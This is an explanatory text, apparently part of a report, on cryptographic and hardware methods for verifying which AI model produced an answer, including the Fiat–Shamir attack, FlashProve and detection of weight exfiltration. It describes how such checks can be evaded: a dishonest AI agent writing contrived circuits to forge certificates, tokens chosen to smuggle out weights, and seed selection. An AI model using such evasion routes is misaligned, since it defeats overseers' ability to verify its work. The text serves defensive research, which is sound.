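To open one entry, the prover sends the entry and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. The verifier uses these to recompute the hashes up to the top and compares the result with the root. A proof of $2^{30}$ entries, about a billion, has 30 levels, so one opening contains 30 hashes of 32 bytes, or 960 bytes, plus the entry itself. If the entries are also 32 bytes long, the whole proof takes up 34 gigabytes. To open the same entry in two different ways, a prover would have to produce two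 different inputs with the same hash somewhere on the path.

Kilian's protocol then has four steps.

1. The verifier picks a hash function from a suitable family.
2. The prover writes the PCP, builds the tree and sends the root.
3. The verifier tosses coins and sends the list of places it wants to read.
4. The prover opens those places. The verifier checks each opening against the root and applies the PCP's test to the entries.

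Suppose one test reads three places and catches a false claim half the time. Forty tests reduce the chance of missing a false claim to less than one in a trillion. They open 120 places, which takes about 115 kilobytes. Kilian's protocol is an argument, like every protocol that relies on a short commitment, which means it is sound only against provers with limited computing power.

### The Fiat–Shamir transform

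In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way to replace a verifier that sends only random numbers by having the prover compute each number itself as a hash of the conversation so far. Silvio Micali applied this to Kilian's protocol in 1994. The prover builds the tree, hashes the claim together with the root, and uses the output to choose which places to open. The certificate is the root and the openings. Anyone can recompute the hash, work out which places the prover had to open, and check them without contacting the prover.

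The prover still can't prepare for the questions, because changing any entry changes the root and therefore all the questions. The transform works only for protocols in which the prover can see the verifier's coin flips, so it doesn't work for the shuffled-graph protocol.

A cheating prover does gain one advantage because it can retry in private. It can alter its false proof slightly, hash it, and repeat until the questions miss the errors. In a live exchange, the verifier would see the first failure. Guan and colleagues therefore consider an error of about $2^{-40}$ sufficient when the verifier watches every attempt, whereas Flock, a recent SNARK for hash computations, is designed by default to require about $2^{128}$ work from a cheating prover. At a billion attempts per second, $2^{40}$ attempts take 18 minutes and $2^{128}$ take about $10^{22}$ years. In the example above, the prover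 would need 128 tests instead of 40, and the certificate would grow to about 370 kilobytes, less whatever is saved by sending shared hashes only once.

The hash must also cover the claim itself. Programmers have left it out in several modern proof systems, which lets a prover pass every check with a false claim. In the sum-check example, the cheating prover claimed that the sum of $g = 2x_1x_2 + 3x_2x_3 + x_1$ was 15, and the verifier caught it because $g(5, 20, 7)$ is 19, not 12. If the hash does not cover $g$, the prover can finish the false messages first and then change the polynomial to $2x_1x_2 + 3x_2x_3 + 40x_1$. The random choices stay the same and the new polynomial equals 12 at that point, so every check passes even though its true sum is 69, not 15. The prover can't freely choose which false claim it proves, but a false claim with random numbers in it can still do damage, for example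 if one of the numbers is an amount of money.

### SNARKs and their main families

Certificates of this kind are now called SNARKs, short for "succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge". "Succinct" means the certificate is far smaller than the computation and usually much quicker to check. "Of knowledge" means whoever produces an accepted certificate must hold the underlying data, such as model weights that match a commitment. Micali's openings reveal some entries of the proof, which may expose parts of that data. A *zkSNARK* masks these entries with random values so that the certificate is also zero knowledge. Unlike a zero-knowledge conversation, the certificate remains convincing when someone passes it on.

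The families differ mainly in how the prover commits. Hash trees give certificates of tens or hundreds of kilobytes, while commitments built on elliptic curves give much smaller ones. An elliptic curve supplies a set of points that a computer can add together. Multiplying a fixed point $G$ by a number $s$ is easy, but recovering $s$ from $sG$, the *discrete logarithm problem*, is believed to be infeasible.

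In a scheme that Aniket Kate, Gregory Zaverucha and Ian Goldberg published in 2010, a set-up procedure picks a secret number $s$ and publishes $G, sG, s^2G$ and so on. From these points, a prover can compute $f(s)G$ for any polynomial $f$ up to a fixed degree without knowing $s$, and this one point is its commitment to $f$. To prove that $f(r) = v$, the prover commits in the same way to

$$q(X) = \frac{f(X) - v}{X - r},$$

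which is a polynomial only if $f(r) = v$. The verifier then checks that $f(s) - v = q(s)(s - r)$. It doesn't know these numbers, but some curves have a *pairing*, an operation that can check one multiplication between numbers hidden in points.

Anyone who knows $s$ can compute $(f(s) - v)/(s - r)$ for a false value $v$ and pass the same check. The people who run the set-up must therefore destroy $s$. In practice, many participants each contribute a random factor, and $s$ stays secret if at least one of them deletes their factor.

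| Family | Example | Certificate size | Secret set-up | Resists quantum computers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairings, one circuit | Groth16 | about 200 bytes | new one for every circuit | no |
| Pairings, any circuit up to a size limit | PLONK | under 1 kB | one for all circuits | no |
| Elliptic curves without pairings | Bulletproofs | a few kB | none | no |
| Hash functions | STARKs | tens to hundreds of kB | none | probably |
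| Lattices | LaBRADOR | tens of kB | none | probably, with more doubt since 2026 |

A large quantum computer could break all the elliptic-curve systems by using Peter Shor's algorithm to find discrete logarithms. Bulletproofs are short, but they are also slow to check because the verifier's work grows in proportion to the size of the circuit. Lattice systems rely on the difficulty of finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids.

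Hash-based provers can be fast. In tests by Guan and colleagues, Flock took 19.8 seconds on one processor core to prove about a million steps of the hash function BLAKE3. Developers often shrink a hash-based certificate by using Groth16 to prove that the certificate passes its checks. The result is about 200 bytes long but, like other Groth16 proofs, it requires a secret set-up and is vulnerable to quantum computers.

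### What a certificate assumes

An interactive GKR proof about a public input relies on no unproven mathematics, whereas a SNARK needs a commitment that is binding. A hash tree is binding if its hash function is collision-resistant. Whether the 2010 scheme is binding depends on the elliptic curve and on $s$ having been destroyed.

The code must also be correct. To compare two numbers, for example, a circuit splits them into bits and must require that each bit $b$ satisfies $b(b-1) = 0$. If a programmer forgets this condition, a cheating prover can use any field element as a "bit" and produce a valid certificate for a wrong comparison.

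Finally, the Fiat–Shamir hash has to be as unpredictable as a verifier's coin flips. The usual security proofs treat it as a *random oracle*, an idealized function with perfectly random outputs, but a real hash function is a short public program. The blog post *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025) warns that such ideal models can make people confident in schemes that are totally insecure in practice. Until 2025, the only known failures were in protocols that researchers had designed to fail.

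### The 2025 attack on Fiat–Shamir

*How to Prove False Statements* (Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov, 2025) describes an attack on a standard, widely studied protocol that companies used. The protocol combines GKR with a commitment to the prover's private input and applies the Fiat–Shamir transform. The attack works for every choice of hash function, because the circuit whose output the prover must prove can itself compute the hash.

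In simplified form, GKR begins with the prover's claimed output, and the verifier compares polynomials at a random point $z$. After the Fiat-Shamir transform, $z$ is a hash of the claim and the commitment.

1. The attacker builds a circuit that takes the private input, recomputes the commitment to it, and hashes this to obtain $z$.
2. The circuit outputs the two numbers $z$ and $z - 1$. The multilinear extension of this list is $z - X$, which is zero at $X = z$ and nowhere else.
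3. The attacker claims that the output is $0, 0$, whose extension is zero everywhere.

The claim is always false, since $z$ and $z - 1$ can't both be zero. But the verifier compares the two polynomials at $z$, the only point where they agree, and the attacker can answer honestly from there on. If the hash also covers the circuit's description, the attacker can supply a short digest of that description as part of the private input.

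For any circuit and any output, Khovratovich and his colleagues could also build a second circuit that computes the same function, along with a certificate for the second circuit that passes whether or not the output is right. A customer who tested the second circuit on many inputs would find nothing wrong. The security of a certificate can therefore depend on how someone wrote the program, even if the program always gives correct results.

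The attack doesn't affect live GKR, where nobody can compute the verifier's coins in advance. It is most dangerous for services that accept programs from strangers and prove their outputs. A provider is much less exposed if it proves runs of one fixed neural network and the verifier has inspected the circuit, because such a circuit doesn't need to contain a hash function. The attack doesn't break other SNARKs that use Fiat–Shamir, but they rely on the same unproven assumption about the hash.

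One repair makes the Fiat–Shamir hash too deep for any permitted circuit to compute, but this limits the depth of the programs that the system can handle. In 2025, Gal Arnon and Eylon Yogev proposed adding a specially designed proof-of-work puzzle to the transform instead. They proved that this stops this style of attack in an idealised model.

In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier calls the result exciting in theory but does not expect practical attacks, because the circuits are still highly contrived. That is reasonable for programs that honest people wrote for their own purposes, but less reassuring when the prover is a capable AI agent that also writes the program, because a dishonest agent would submit a contrived circuit.

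### What the AI-found results of 2026 change

AI systems produced several results in 2026 that bear on these assumptions, and those about elliptic curves are the most exposed. Guan and colleagues cite papers from OpenAI and Anthropic that report a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that certain logic problems need exponential time. A group in Bochum then constructed an algorithm that finds elliptic-curve discrete logarithms in less than exponential time if the refutation holds. *What AI math is like* (Vitalik, 2026) notes that most, but not all, of the new algorithms appear too slow to matter at any practical size. Vitalik, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, also mentions a rumoured attack that would take about $n^{1/3}$ steps on a curve with $n$ points, compared with about $n^{1/2}$ for the best general attack. For a 256-bit curve, this would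 reduce the work from $2^{128}$ steps to about $2^{85}$, which is still an enormous amount of computation but no longer out of the question.

The evidence that some attack exists is better than the evidence of its strength. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* report, Anthropic found a weakness in October and OpenAI largely reproduced it in November. Some of the newspaper's sources said the attack needs no quantum computer, and one said it seems to affect only a weaker version of elliptic curve cryptography.

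On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged a faster move to quantum-resistant methods and listed pairing-based cryptography among the systems to look for. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) is less sure, because the agency already preferred larger curves and would probably have published a similar list even without a new attack.

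A few days later, the Ethereum Foundation advised Tornado Cash users to withdraw their money. In *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, Abrams (2026) reports the foundation's warning that today's computers can attack a cryptographic system used by privacy apps such as Tornado Cash, although ordinary Ethereum wallets are safe. Tornado Cash checks withdrawals with Groth16 certificates on a 254-bit pairing curve, so the warning probably concerns pairing-based SNARKs directly.

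These SNARKs would fail badly if their curve were broken. The set-up publishes $sG$, so an attacker who solved that one discrete logarithm would learn $s$ and could forge certificates for every claim that relies on the same set-up. Groth16 has a few such secrets for each circuit. In Bulletproofs, the attacker could open commitments to false values. But Groth16 and Bulletproofs proofs would still hide the prover's private data, because their zero knowledge holds even against unlimited computing power. An old certificate would also still be good evidence if a reliable timestamp showed that it was older than the attack.

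An AI found a quantum algorithm that solves some structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. Valsorda calls this completely theoretical and is reassured that the AI companies found nothing worse. But he is writing about the US encryption and signature standards. Lattice-based SNARKs often use structured lattices too, but with different parameters, so designers will have to assess these SNARKs separately.

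Hash-based SNARKs use neither elliptic curves nor structured lattices. The new algorithms for logic problems could in principle help find two inputs with the same hash, because a formula can describe a hash function. But that formula has tens of thousands of variables, so even an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables may need more than the $2^{128}$ steps of a simple search. Hash-based certificates are therefore the safest choice for records that have to last, unless someone compresses them with a pairing-based SNARK. Guan and colleagues doubt that it is wise to rely on any cryptographic assumption to supervise powerful AI, and they propose a protocol without cryptography for cases where the verifier controls the machine that runs the prover.

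## Can a provider prove which model produced an answer?

When the scheduling agent sends its 200 stops to the other company's agent, it gets text back but can't see which model wrote it. The company may advertise a leading model and run a cheaper one. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes two other ways a customer can get text the advertised model didn't write: a service that forwards requests to various models may swap in a cheaper one, or an attacker may tamper with the tokens. An answer's quality is a poor guide to which model wrote it, because cheap models also write many good answers.

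In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. Answers from 11 of them followed a different distribution from answers generated with Meta's published weights. Some providers may have had innocent reasons, such as compressing the weights to save memory. The test compares many answers, so it can be used to assess a service as a whole but not to identify which model wrote a particular answer.

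A cryptographic proof can show that a particular set of weights produced a given answer. This now works for a model with 400 billion parameters, but only for short texts, and it takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model.

### Committing to the weights

The provider uses a zkSNARK, a short certificate that also hides the prover's private data. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the architecture $A$, including the number and size of the layers, is public and the weights $W$ are private. The protocol runs as follows.

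1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, $\mathsf{Com}(W)$. It does this once per model.
2. The user sends a prompt $x$, and the provider runs the model and returns an output $y$.
3. The provider produces a certificate $\pi$ for this claim: there are weights that match $\mathsf{Com}(W)$, and running $A$ with those weights on $x$ gives $y$.
4. The user checks $\pi$ against $A$, $x$, $y$ and $\mathsf{Com}(W)$, without seeing the weights or running the model.

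The commitment stops the provider from using different weights for different customers, but it doesn't establish what the weights are. If the weights are public, anyone can check that the commitment matches them, as long as the provider reveals any random values used to mask the commitment. If the weights are secret, customers have to trust the provider about which model it is. *Hollow-LLM Attack* shows that a provider can commit to weights that make much of a large network's computation trivial, so a valid certificate doesn't guarantee that the provider did as much computation as a large model normally requires.

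The commitment is more useful if an independent evaluator has tested the model. If the evaluator receives a certificate with every test answer, the results apply to the committed weights. Customers who later receive certificates for the same commitment know they are using the model the evaluator tested.

The user must also know the whole input $x$. Many services put hidden instructions in front of the user's prompt, and the model's output depends on them. Such a provider could not produce a certificate for the user's words alone, and a certificate for the full input would have to reveal the instructions or refer to a commitment to them.

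### Why the proof uses whole numbers

Neural networks normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In the common 32-bit format, $(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000$ gives 0, because the format can't represent 100,000,001 and rounds it down. Subtracting first gives 1. A GPU adds up thousands of products at a time, in an order that can change with the number of other requests it is handling, so two honest runs of the same model may differ in the last digits. If two tokens have almost the same score, the runs may produce different text.

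A proof needs a definite right answer, so most systems convert the network to whole numbers, whose sums are exact in any order. These systems store each weight as a whole number times a common scale. With a scale of 1/16, for example, 0.37 becomes 6, which stands for 0.375. Whole numbers also fit well into a finite field, as long as no result is large enough to wrap round. Adding 4,096 products of 8-bit numbers gives at most about 67 million, which is safe in a field of two billion elements.

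Multiplication, however, changes the scale. The product of two numbers with scale 1/16 has scale 1/256, so the network has to divide by 16 and round after each matrix product. The prover supplies the quotient and remainder for each division. To divide 1,000 by 16, it supplies 62 and 8, and the certificate shows that $1{,}000 = 16 \times 62 + 8$ and that the remainder lies between 0 and 15. Without the condition on the remainder, a cheating prover could use a quotient of 10 and a remainder of 840.

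The certificate therefore covers the whole-number model, whose answers may differ from those of the floating-point model that providers would normally serve. A provider can serve the whole-number model and accept any loss of quality or speed. If it serves the floating-point model instead, it will sometimes give an honest answer that it cannot prove.

### Matrix products, softmax and normalisation

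The sum-check protocol checks the matrix products. When the verifier needs the value of the weights' multilinear extension at a random point, the prover supplies it and uses the commitment to prove that it is correct. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents another method. Multiplying an input with $a$ rows and $n$ columns by a weight matrix with $n$ rows and $b$ columns takes $anb$ multiplications, but the number of conditions to check grows like $an + nb$. For 1,000 tokens and a square matrix of width 4,096, that is about 17 billion multiplications and 21 million conditions. The prover can also reuse the proof for a weight matrix in later runs.

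The steps between the matrix products are harder because they don't consist of additions and multiplications. One is *softmax*, which a model uses in attention, the mechanism that decides how much each earlier token counts when the model processes the current one. Softmax turns a list of scores $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into positive shares that add up to 1:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

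The exponential function has no short formula in field arithmetic. But when the scores are whole numbers within a known range, a public table can list all the rounded exponentials in advance. The prover then only has to show, using a *lookup argument*, that each pair of score and exponential it used appears in the table.

Suppose the table contains 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the prover used the values 4, 2 and 4. It commits to this list and to how often it used each entry: 1 zero times, 2 once, 4 twice and 8 zero times. The verifier then checks the identity

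$$\frac{1}{X-4} + \frac{1}{X-2} + \frac{1}{X-4} = \frac{1}{X-2} + \frac{2}{X-4}$$

at a random $X$. If the prover had used 5, the left side would have a term $1/(X-5)$ that nothing on the right side could match, and the two sides would differ at almost every $X$. The same method works for pairs if the verifier first merges each pair $(a, b)$ into one number, $a + \beta b$, with a random $\beta$. In a real system, sum-check proves the totals on both sides, so the verifier never reads the lists.

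A table of exponentials for 16-bit scores would need 65,536 entries. Since $e^{a+b} = e^a e^b$, the prover can split each score into its upper and lower eight bits, look up the exponential of each half in a 256-entry table, and multiply the results. It then divides by the sum of the exponentials using a quotient and a remainder.

*Normalisation* keeps the numbers in each layer at a similar size, often by dividing them by the square root of their average square. The prover supplies the rounded-down root $s$ of a number $t$ and shows that $s^2 \le t < (s+1)^2$. For $t = 50$, $s$ must be 7, because 49 is at most 50 and 64 is greater. At the end of the network, the prover uses lookups again to show that the chosen token has the highest score, by proving that subtracting any other token's score from the chosen token's score never gives a negative number.

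### From zkLLM to a 400-billion-parameter model

In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang published zkLLM, an early system for models with billions of parameters. It ran lookups in parallel on a GPU and split exponentials as described above. Later systems handled larger models or produced proofs faster. The table gives reported proving times, which are only roughly comparable because the hardware and the claims differ.

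| System | Model size (parameters) | What the prover proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | one pass through the model, on a GPU | under 15 minutes |
| zkGPT (2025) | about 0.1 billion (GPT-2) | one pass through the model | under 25 seconds |
| zkPyTorch (2025) | 8 billion | one token, on one processor core | 150 seconds |
| VerInf | 400 billion | 1,000 tokens, on a small Nvidia DGX Spark | 14.3 hours |
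| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion | 1,024 tokens, on one H100 GPU | about 58 seconds |

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* applied its reusable matrix proofs to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The resulting system, ZK-DeepSeek, produces certificates of the same size however many layers the model has. Wang's *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model layer by layer. Separate machines can prove the layers at the same time, but because each layer's output is the next layer's input, the verifier must check that neighbouring proofs refer to the same intermediate values. DeepProve (2026) proves the generation of every token in a model's reply, whereas earlier systems typically covered only part of this process.

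The zkPyTorch figure comes from noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. At that rate, proving a million tokens would take one core almost five years. noze also describes a commercial system with a 16,000-token window, which the start-up Attestable announced in August 2026. Attestable labels its benchmarks as alpha results on a single H100.

### What FlashProve does

FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, has the most detailed public record of any system at this scale. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights are public.

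Maverick is a *mixture-of-experts* model, so many of its layers contain alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026) reports that each such layer has 128 experts plus one that every token uses, and that only about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion parameters are active for any one token. A small network, the router, picks one of the 128 experts for each token. FlashProve's prover therefore works through only the active experts, and also proves that the router picked the right ones. The certificate hides the choice of experts, the weights and the intermediate values.

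The provider first spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that one commitment covers about 16 million requests. The customer downloads a little over six megabytes once, then an 18.78-megabyte certificate for each request. Each certificate is several thousand times as large as the text it certifies, but far smaller than the 93.6 gigabytes that VerInf produced for a similar number of tokens.

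*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that checking a FlashProve certificate takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or about 21 seconds on one, without a GPU. VerInf's check took 17.7 hours on 20 cores. FlashProve builds its certificates from hash functions, so the recent results on elliptic curves and structured lattices don't directly affect them, whereas zkLLM relies on elliptic curves.

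A single request takes about 58 seconds to prove. The prover can also process 24 requests together in about 223 seconds, because the requests share part of the work of checking the weights against the commitment. With 24 windows of 1,024 tokens each, that comes to 110 tokens a second. Larger batches add little speed. Razzaq gives 123 tokens a second for a batch of 64, a size that is unreliable on GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory.

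The rate of 110 tokens a second includes the prompt. In the main test, each certificate checked only the first output token after the prompt and confirmed that it had the highest score. 孙 reports that the researchers also tested certificates covering every token of a reply and found no measurable increase in proving time. This is plausible because the prover must process the whole window anyway. The rate in that test was 39.1 tokens a second, counting only the reply.

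The figure of 70 to 95 times ordinary inference also depends on the baseline. The researchers ran the same model on eight H100s with vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. Per GPU, proving took about 72 times as long as vLLM took to process the same requests, and about 94 times as long at the heaviest load they tested. But this baseline covers only the stage in which the model reads text, which is much faster per token than writing. For requests with long replies, the ratio of proving time to total GPU time would be lower.

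### Limits on context and decoding

FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, prompt and reply together, which is about two pages of English. This is enough for a short question but not for most work people give to agents.

The tests also assumed *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks the token with the highest score. Many services instead choose among likely tokens at random. To prove such an answer, a provider would also have to prove where the random numbers came from, for example by deriving them from a seed it committed to before seeing the prompt. If it could choose the seed afterwards, it could try thousands and certify the answer it liked best, which would still be a genuine output of the committed model.

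The provider sends the answer first and proves it later, on separate hardware. Users don't have to wait for the proof, but they may act on a tampered answer before learning that it has no valid proof. If the tampered answer leaked secret information, detecting the tampering later can't undo the leak.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that Anthropic calls the release "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda". According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy the system.

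### What the Lean proofs cover

Claude, Anthropic's model, helped build FlashProve, and Constantin notes that Claude's choices can be hard to audit. The researchers therefore stated and proved the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

The system has two verifiers. The slow one is written in Lean and proved there to accept only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The fast one is written in C++ for daily use. The two agreed on every test certificate, but no theorem guarantees that they always will. Pogorelec adds that the technical paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code are three separate descriptions of the system, and that Anthropic does not promise that they match. Somebody still has to read the Lean statements and check whether they match the paper.

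The prover has no formal proof of correctness. This doesn't affect soundness, which holds against any prover. But a bug in the prover can make honest certificates fail, or it can leak information about the weights, for example by reusing random values that should be fresh. So the customer relies mainly on the verifier, while a company that wants to protect its weights also has to trust the prover's code. Users who need the strongest guarantee could run the Lean verifier on the few certificates that matter most to them.

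A Lean proof also cannot remove the Fiat–Shamir transform's unproven assumption about the hash function. However, a fixed network like the one in FlashProve's tests gives an attacker little opportunity to use the 2025 attack.

### The cost of proving a long agent run

One use Anthropic proposes is proving that a search found nothing. Before releasing a software update, a company might prove that a certain model used at least a million tokens to look for vulnerabilities in the update and found none.

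At 110 tokens a second, a million tokens take about 2.5 hours on one H100, which comes to less than eight dollars if an H100 costs three dollars an hour. If all the tokens are output, 39.1 a second is the better rate to use, and the run takes 7.1 hours. The run would need at least 977 certificates, which take up about 18 gigabytes. Checking them one after another at 17 seconds each would take 4.6 hours. A single thread needs only 21 seconds per certificate, so a computer with 24 threads could check many at once and might finish in about a quarter of an hour, if it has enough memory.

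These figures are lower bounds because they treat the run as 977 unrelated texts. In a real run, the agent's 500,000th token may depend on a file it read at the start. FlashProve can't prove that step, and a certificate for the last 1,024 tokens alone would describe a computation that left out all the earlier tokens.

A larger window would also increase the work per token, because in ordinary attention the model compares every token with all the earlier ones. The 977 separate windows contain about 500 million such pairs, while a single text of a million tokens contains 500 billion. Each pair needs its own softmax entry in every part of the model that uses full attention. The increase would be smaller for models that restrict attention to nearby tokens in most layers.

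Agents also call their model many times. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls and its record grows by 10,000 tokens each time. If every certificate starts from the beginning of the record, the prover must process 50.5 million tokens, which takes 128 GPU-hours even at the rate for short windows. To avoid this, a later system could commit to the model's stored intermediate results after each call and continue the next certificate from there.

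Random spot checks could save money. A provider would sign every answer when it sends it, keep the records, and prove only the answers that the customer later picks at random. With a sample of 1%, proving takes about as much GPU time as inference. A provider that swapped models in 500 answers would go undetected with probability $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. But a single altered answer has a 99% chance of going undetected, so spot checks suit a customer who suspects the provider of cutting costs better than one who fears a targeted attack. The customer also has to treat a missing proof as a failed one.

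To prove every answer as fast as it serves them, a provider would need 70 to 95 proving GPUs for each GPU that serves customers. The safety organisation FAR.AI expects this gap to keep closing. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), its account of a meeting on verification, says that proofs used to be many orders of magnitude slower than inference and that real-time proofs for frontier models are becoming plausible in the coming years.

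### Hardware attestation

Other checks need far less computing but require the customer to trust something else. With hardware attestation, the customer trusts the chip's manufacturer, which puts a secret signing key into each processor and certifies it. When the machine starts, the processor hashes the software it loads and signs the result. The customer can check the signature and compare the hash with that of a program they have inspected. If this program also hashes the model's weights and signs each answer, the signature ties the answer to the weights.

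Running a model in a GPU's protected mode slows inference very little. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues measured an overhead below 7% for most typical language-model queries and close to zero for the largest models and longest texts. Most of the delay came from encrypting data moving between the CPU and the GPU. The model also keeps its usual floating-point format and context length.

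Physical attacks are the main weakness of hardware attestation. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a home-made device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. By observing the encrypted traffic, they extracted the signing keys of current Intel and AMD processors. An attacker with these keys can forge attestations, including those meant to show that a model runs on a protected Nvidia GPU. Intel and AMD say their products are not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind. That limit is reasonable when the concern is remote hackers, but in model substitution the suspect is often the provider, which has physical access to the servers.

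Some designs require the customer to trust less hardware. The trusted part can be much smaller if it only checks the work of an untrusted processor, as in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, but the customer still has to trust that part.

### Recomputing a sample of the answers

A verifier that has the model's weights can run the model again and compare the results. This takes less computing time than the original run because the verifier has the finished text and can process all its tokens at once. It also needs to recompute only a sample.

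It is hard to prove which model produced an answer because rounding can make two honest runs of the same model differ. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues worked on this problem to stop thieves from smuggling a model's weights out of a data centre. Anthropic limits how much data can leave its servers, but the servers have to send out the model's answers, which the researchers estimate at about a terabyte of tokens a day. An attacker inside the system could hide pieces of the weights in those answers.

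The check requires the verifier to know the random seed. A model that samples at random can use the seed to generate a random number for each token, add it to the token's score, and pick the token with the highest total. With the same seed, the verifier normally gets the same token. If the tokens differ, the verifier compares their totals. A small gap is probably due to rounding, but a large one is suspicious. Hiding stolen weights in the output would produce many large gaps, because a token chosen to encode part of the weights is very unlikely to be the one with the highest total.

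Any tolerance leaves some room for cheating, because an attacker can still choose between tokens that are nearly tied. In tests on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the method reduced the information an attacker could smuggle out to less than 0.5% of what was possible without it, so stealing the weights would take more than 200 times as long. It wrongly flagged 0.01% of honestly generated tokens.

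The same approach can detect model substitution. In *DiFR* (2025), Adam Karvonen and co-workers used 300 tokens of output to distinguish a model almost perfectly from a copy whose weights had been compressed to four bits. A very short answer may not provide enough evidence, and detecting a substitute that differs only slightly from the original requires a longer sample.

Some systems also record a fingerprint of the model's intermediate values. TOPLOC, which the company Prime Intellect published in 2025, needs 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, so its records are thousands of times smaller than FlashProve's certificates. Fingerprints alone don't prove that the large model wrote the answer. A provider could write it with a small model, then obtain genuine fingerprints by passing the finished text once through the large one, which takes much less compute than writing with it. The verifier therefore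 also has to check that the large model would have chosen those tokens.

All these methods require the verifier to hold the weights. Anyone with enough hardware can do this for an open model. For a secret model, the verifier must be the company or an outsider it trusts with the weights, and the customer must trust that verifier.

### Checks built on private inference

*Private inference* lets a provider run a model on a prompt it can't read. The user may encrypt the prompt in a way that still allows computation, or split it between several servers so that none sees it whole. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) shows that anyone who has such a system can also use it to verify the computation, which takes a few extra tokens.

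A provider that can't read the input can't tell a test from a real request. If the user mixes in test material for which they already know the right model's output, a provider that runs a cheaper model will probably get the test wrong. The provider can't run the right model for the test alone, because it doesn't know where the test is.

The method adds only a few tokens, but it requires private inference, which is usually much slower than ordinary inference, so it is attractive mainly to people who already need privacy. Its security also depends on that privacy. If the servers that hold the parts of a prompt secretly share them, they can read the prompt, find the test, and use the promised model only for that part.

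### A proof of origin

None of these methods proves that an answer is true. If the routing company proves that its best model wrote "no shorter route exists", this confirms that the scheduling agent got the model it paid for, but the answer may still be a guess.

The certificate also doesn't verify the input $x$, which for an agent includes web pages, files and the results of other programs. If the model's answer relies on route-planning software, the certificate doesn't show that the software ran correctly, or that it ran at all.

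A proof can show that a model used a million tokens to check a software update and reported no vulnerability. But a company that wanted this result could have given the model a vague prompt or left out the riskiest files, so a customer would have to read the prompt before relying on the proof. Similarly, proofs of inference can confirm to regulators that a company's chips did the work it reported, but can't rule out that other chips were training a new model at the same time.

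## Can a proof show that a model is accurate, properly trained or safe?

A proof of inference shows which weights produced an answer, but not whether those weights make a good model. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) gives the example of a seller who wants a million dollars for a model that is 80% accurate on a set of test examples. The buyer can check that figure on a few thousand examples of its own, but finding out whether 80% is good is harder. If the model predicts which parcels will arrive late, a much better one may exist, or lateness may depend so much on chance that nobody could do better.

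### Checking that a model is nearly the best in its class

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, asked when a buyer can settle this with less data than it would need to train a model itself. In their setting, an unknown distribution $\mathcal{D}$ produces examples $(x, y)$, where $x$ describes a parcel and $y$ is 1 if it was late and 0 if it was not. The error $L_\mathcal{D}(h)$ of a model $h$ is the probability that it predicts $y$ wrongly. For a class $\mathcal{H}$ of candidate models, $L_\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{H})$ is the lowest error that any of them can reach. A model is *$\varepsilon$-good* if

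$$L_\mathcal{D}(h) \le L_\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{H}) + \varepsilon.$$

The prover and the verifier each draw examples and exchange messages, and the verifier then outputs a model or rejects. Two conditions must hold for every distribution:

- *Completeness*: with an honest prover, the verifier outputs an $\varepsilon$-good model with probability at least $1 - \delta$.
- *Soundness*: whatever the prover does, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the verifier either rejects or outputs an $\varepsilon$-good model.

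If $\varepsilon = 0.02$, $\delta = 0.01$ and the best model in the class is wrong about 15% of parcels, a dishonest seller has at most a 1% chance of selling a model that is wrong about more than 17%. The guarantee only compares the model with the best one in the class, so if every model in the class is poor, the buyer may still get a poor one.

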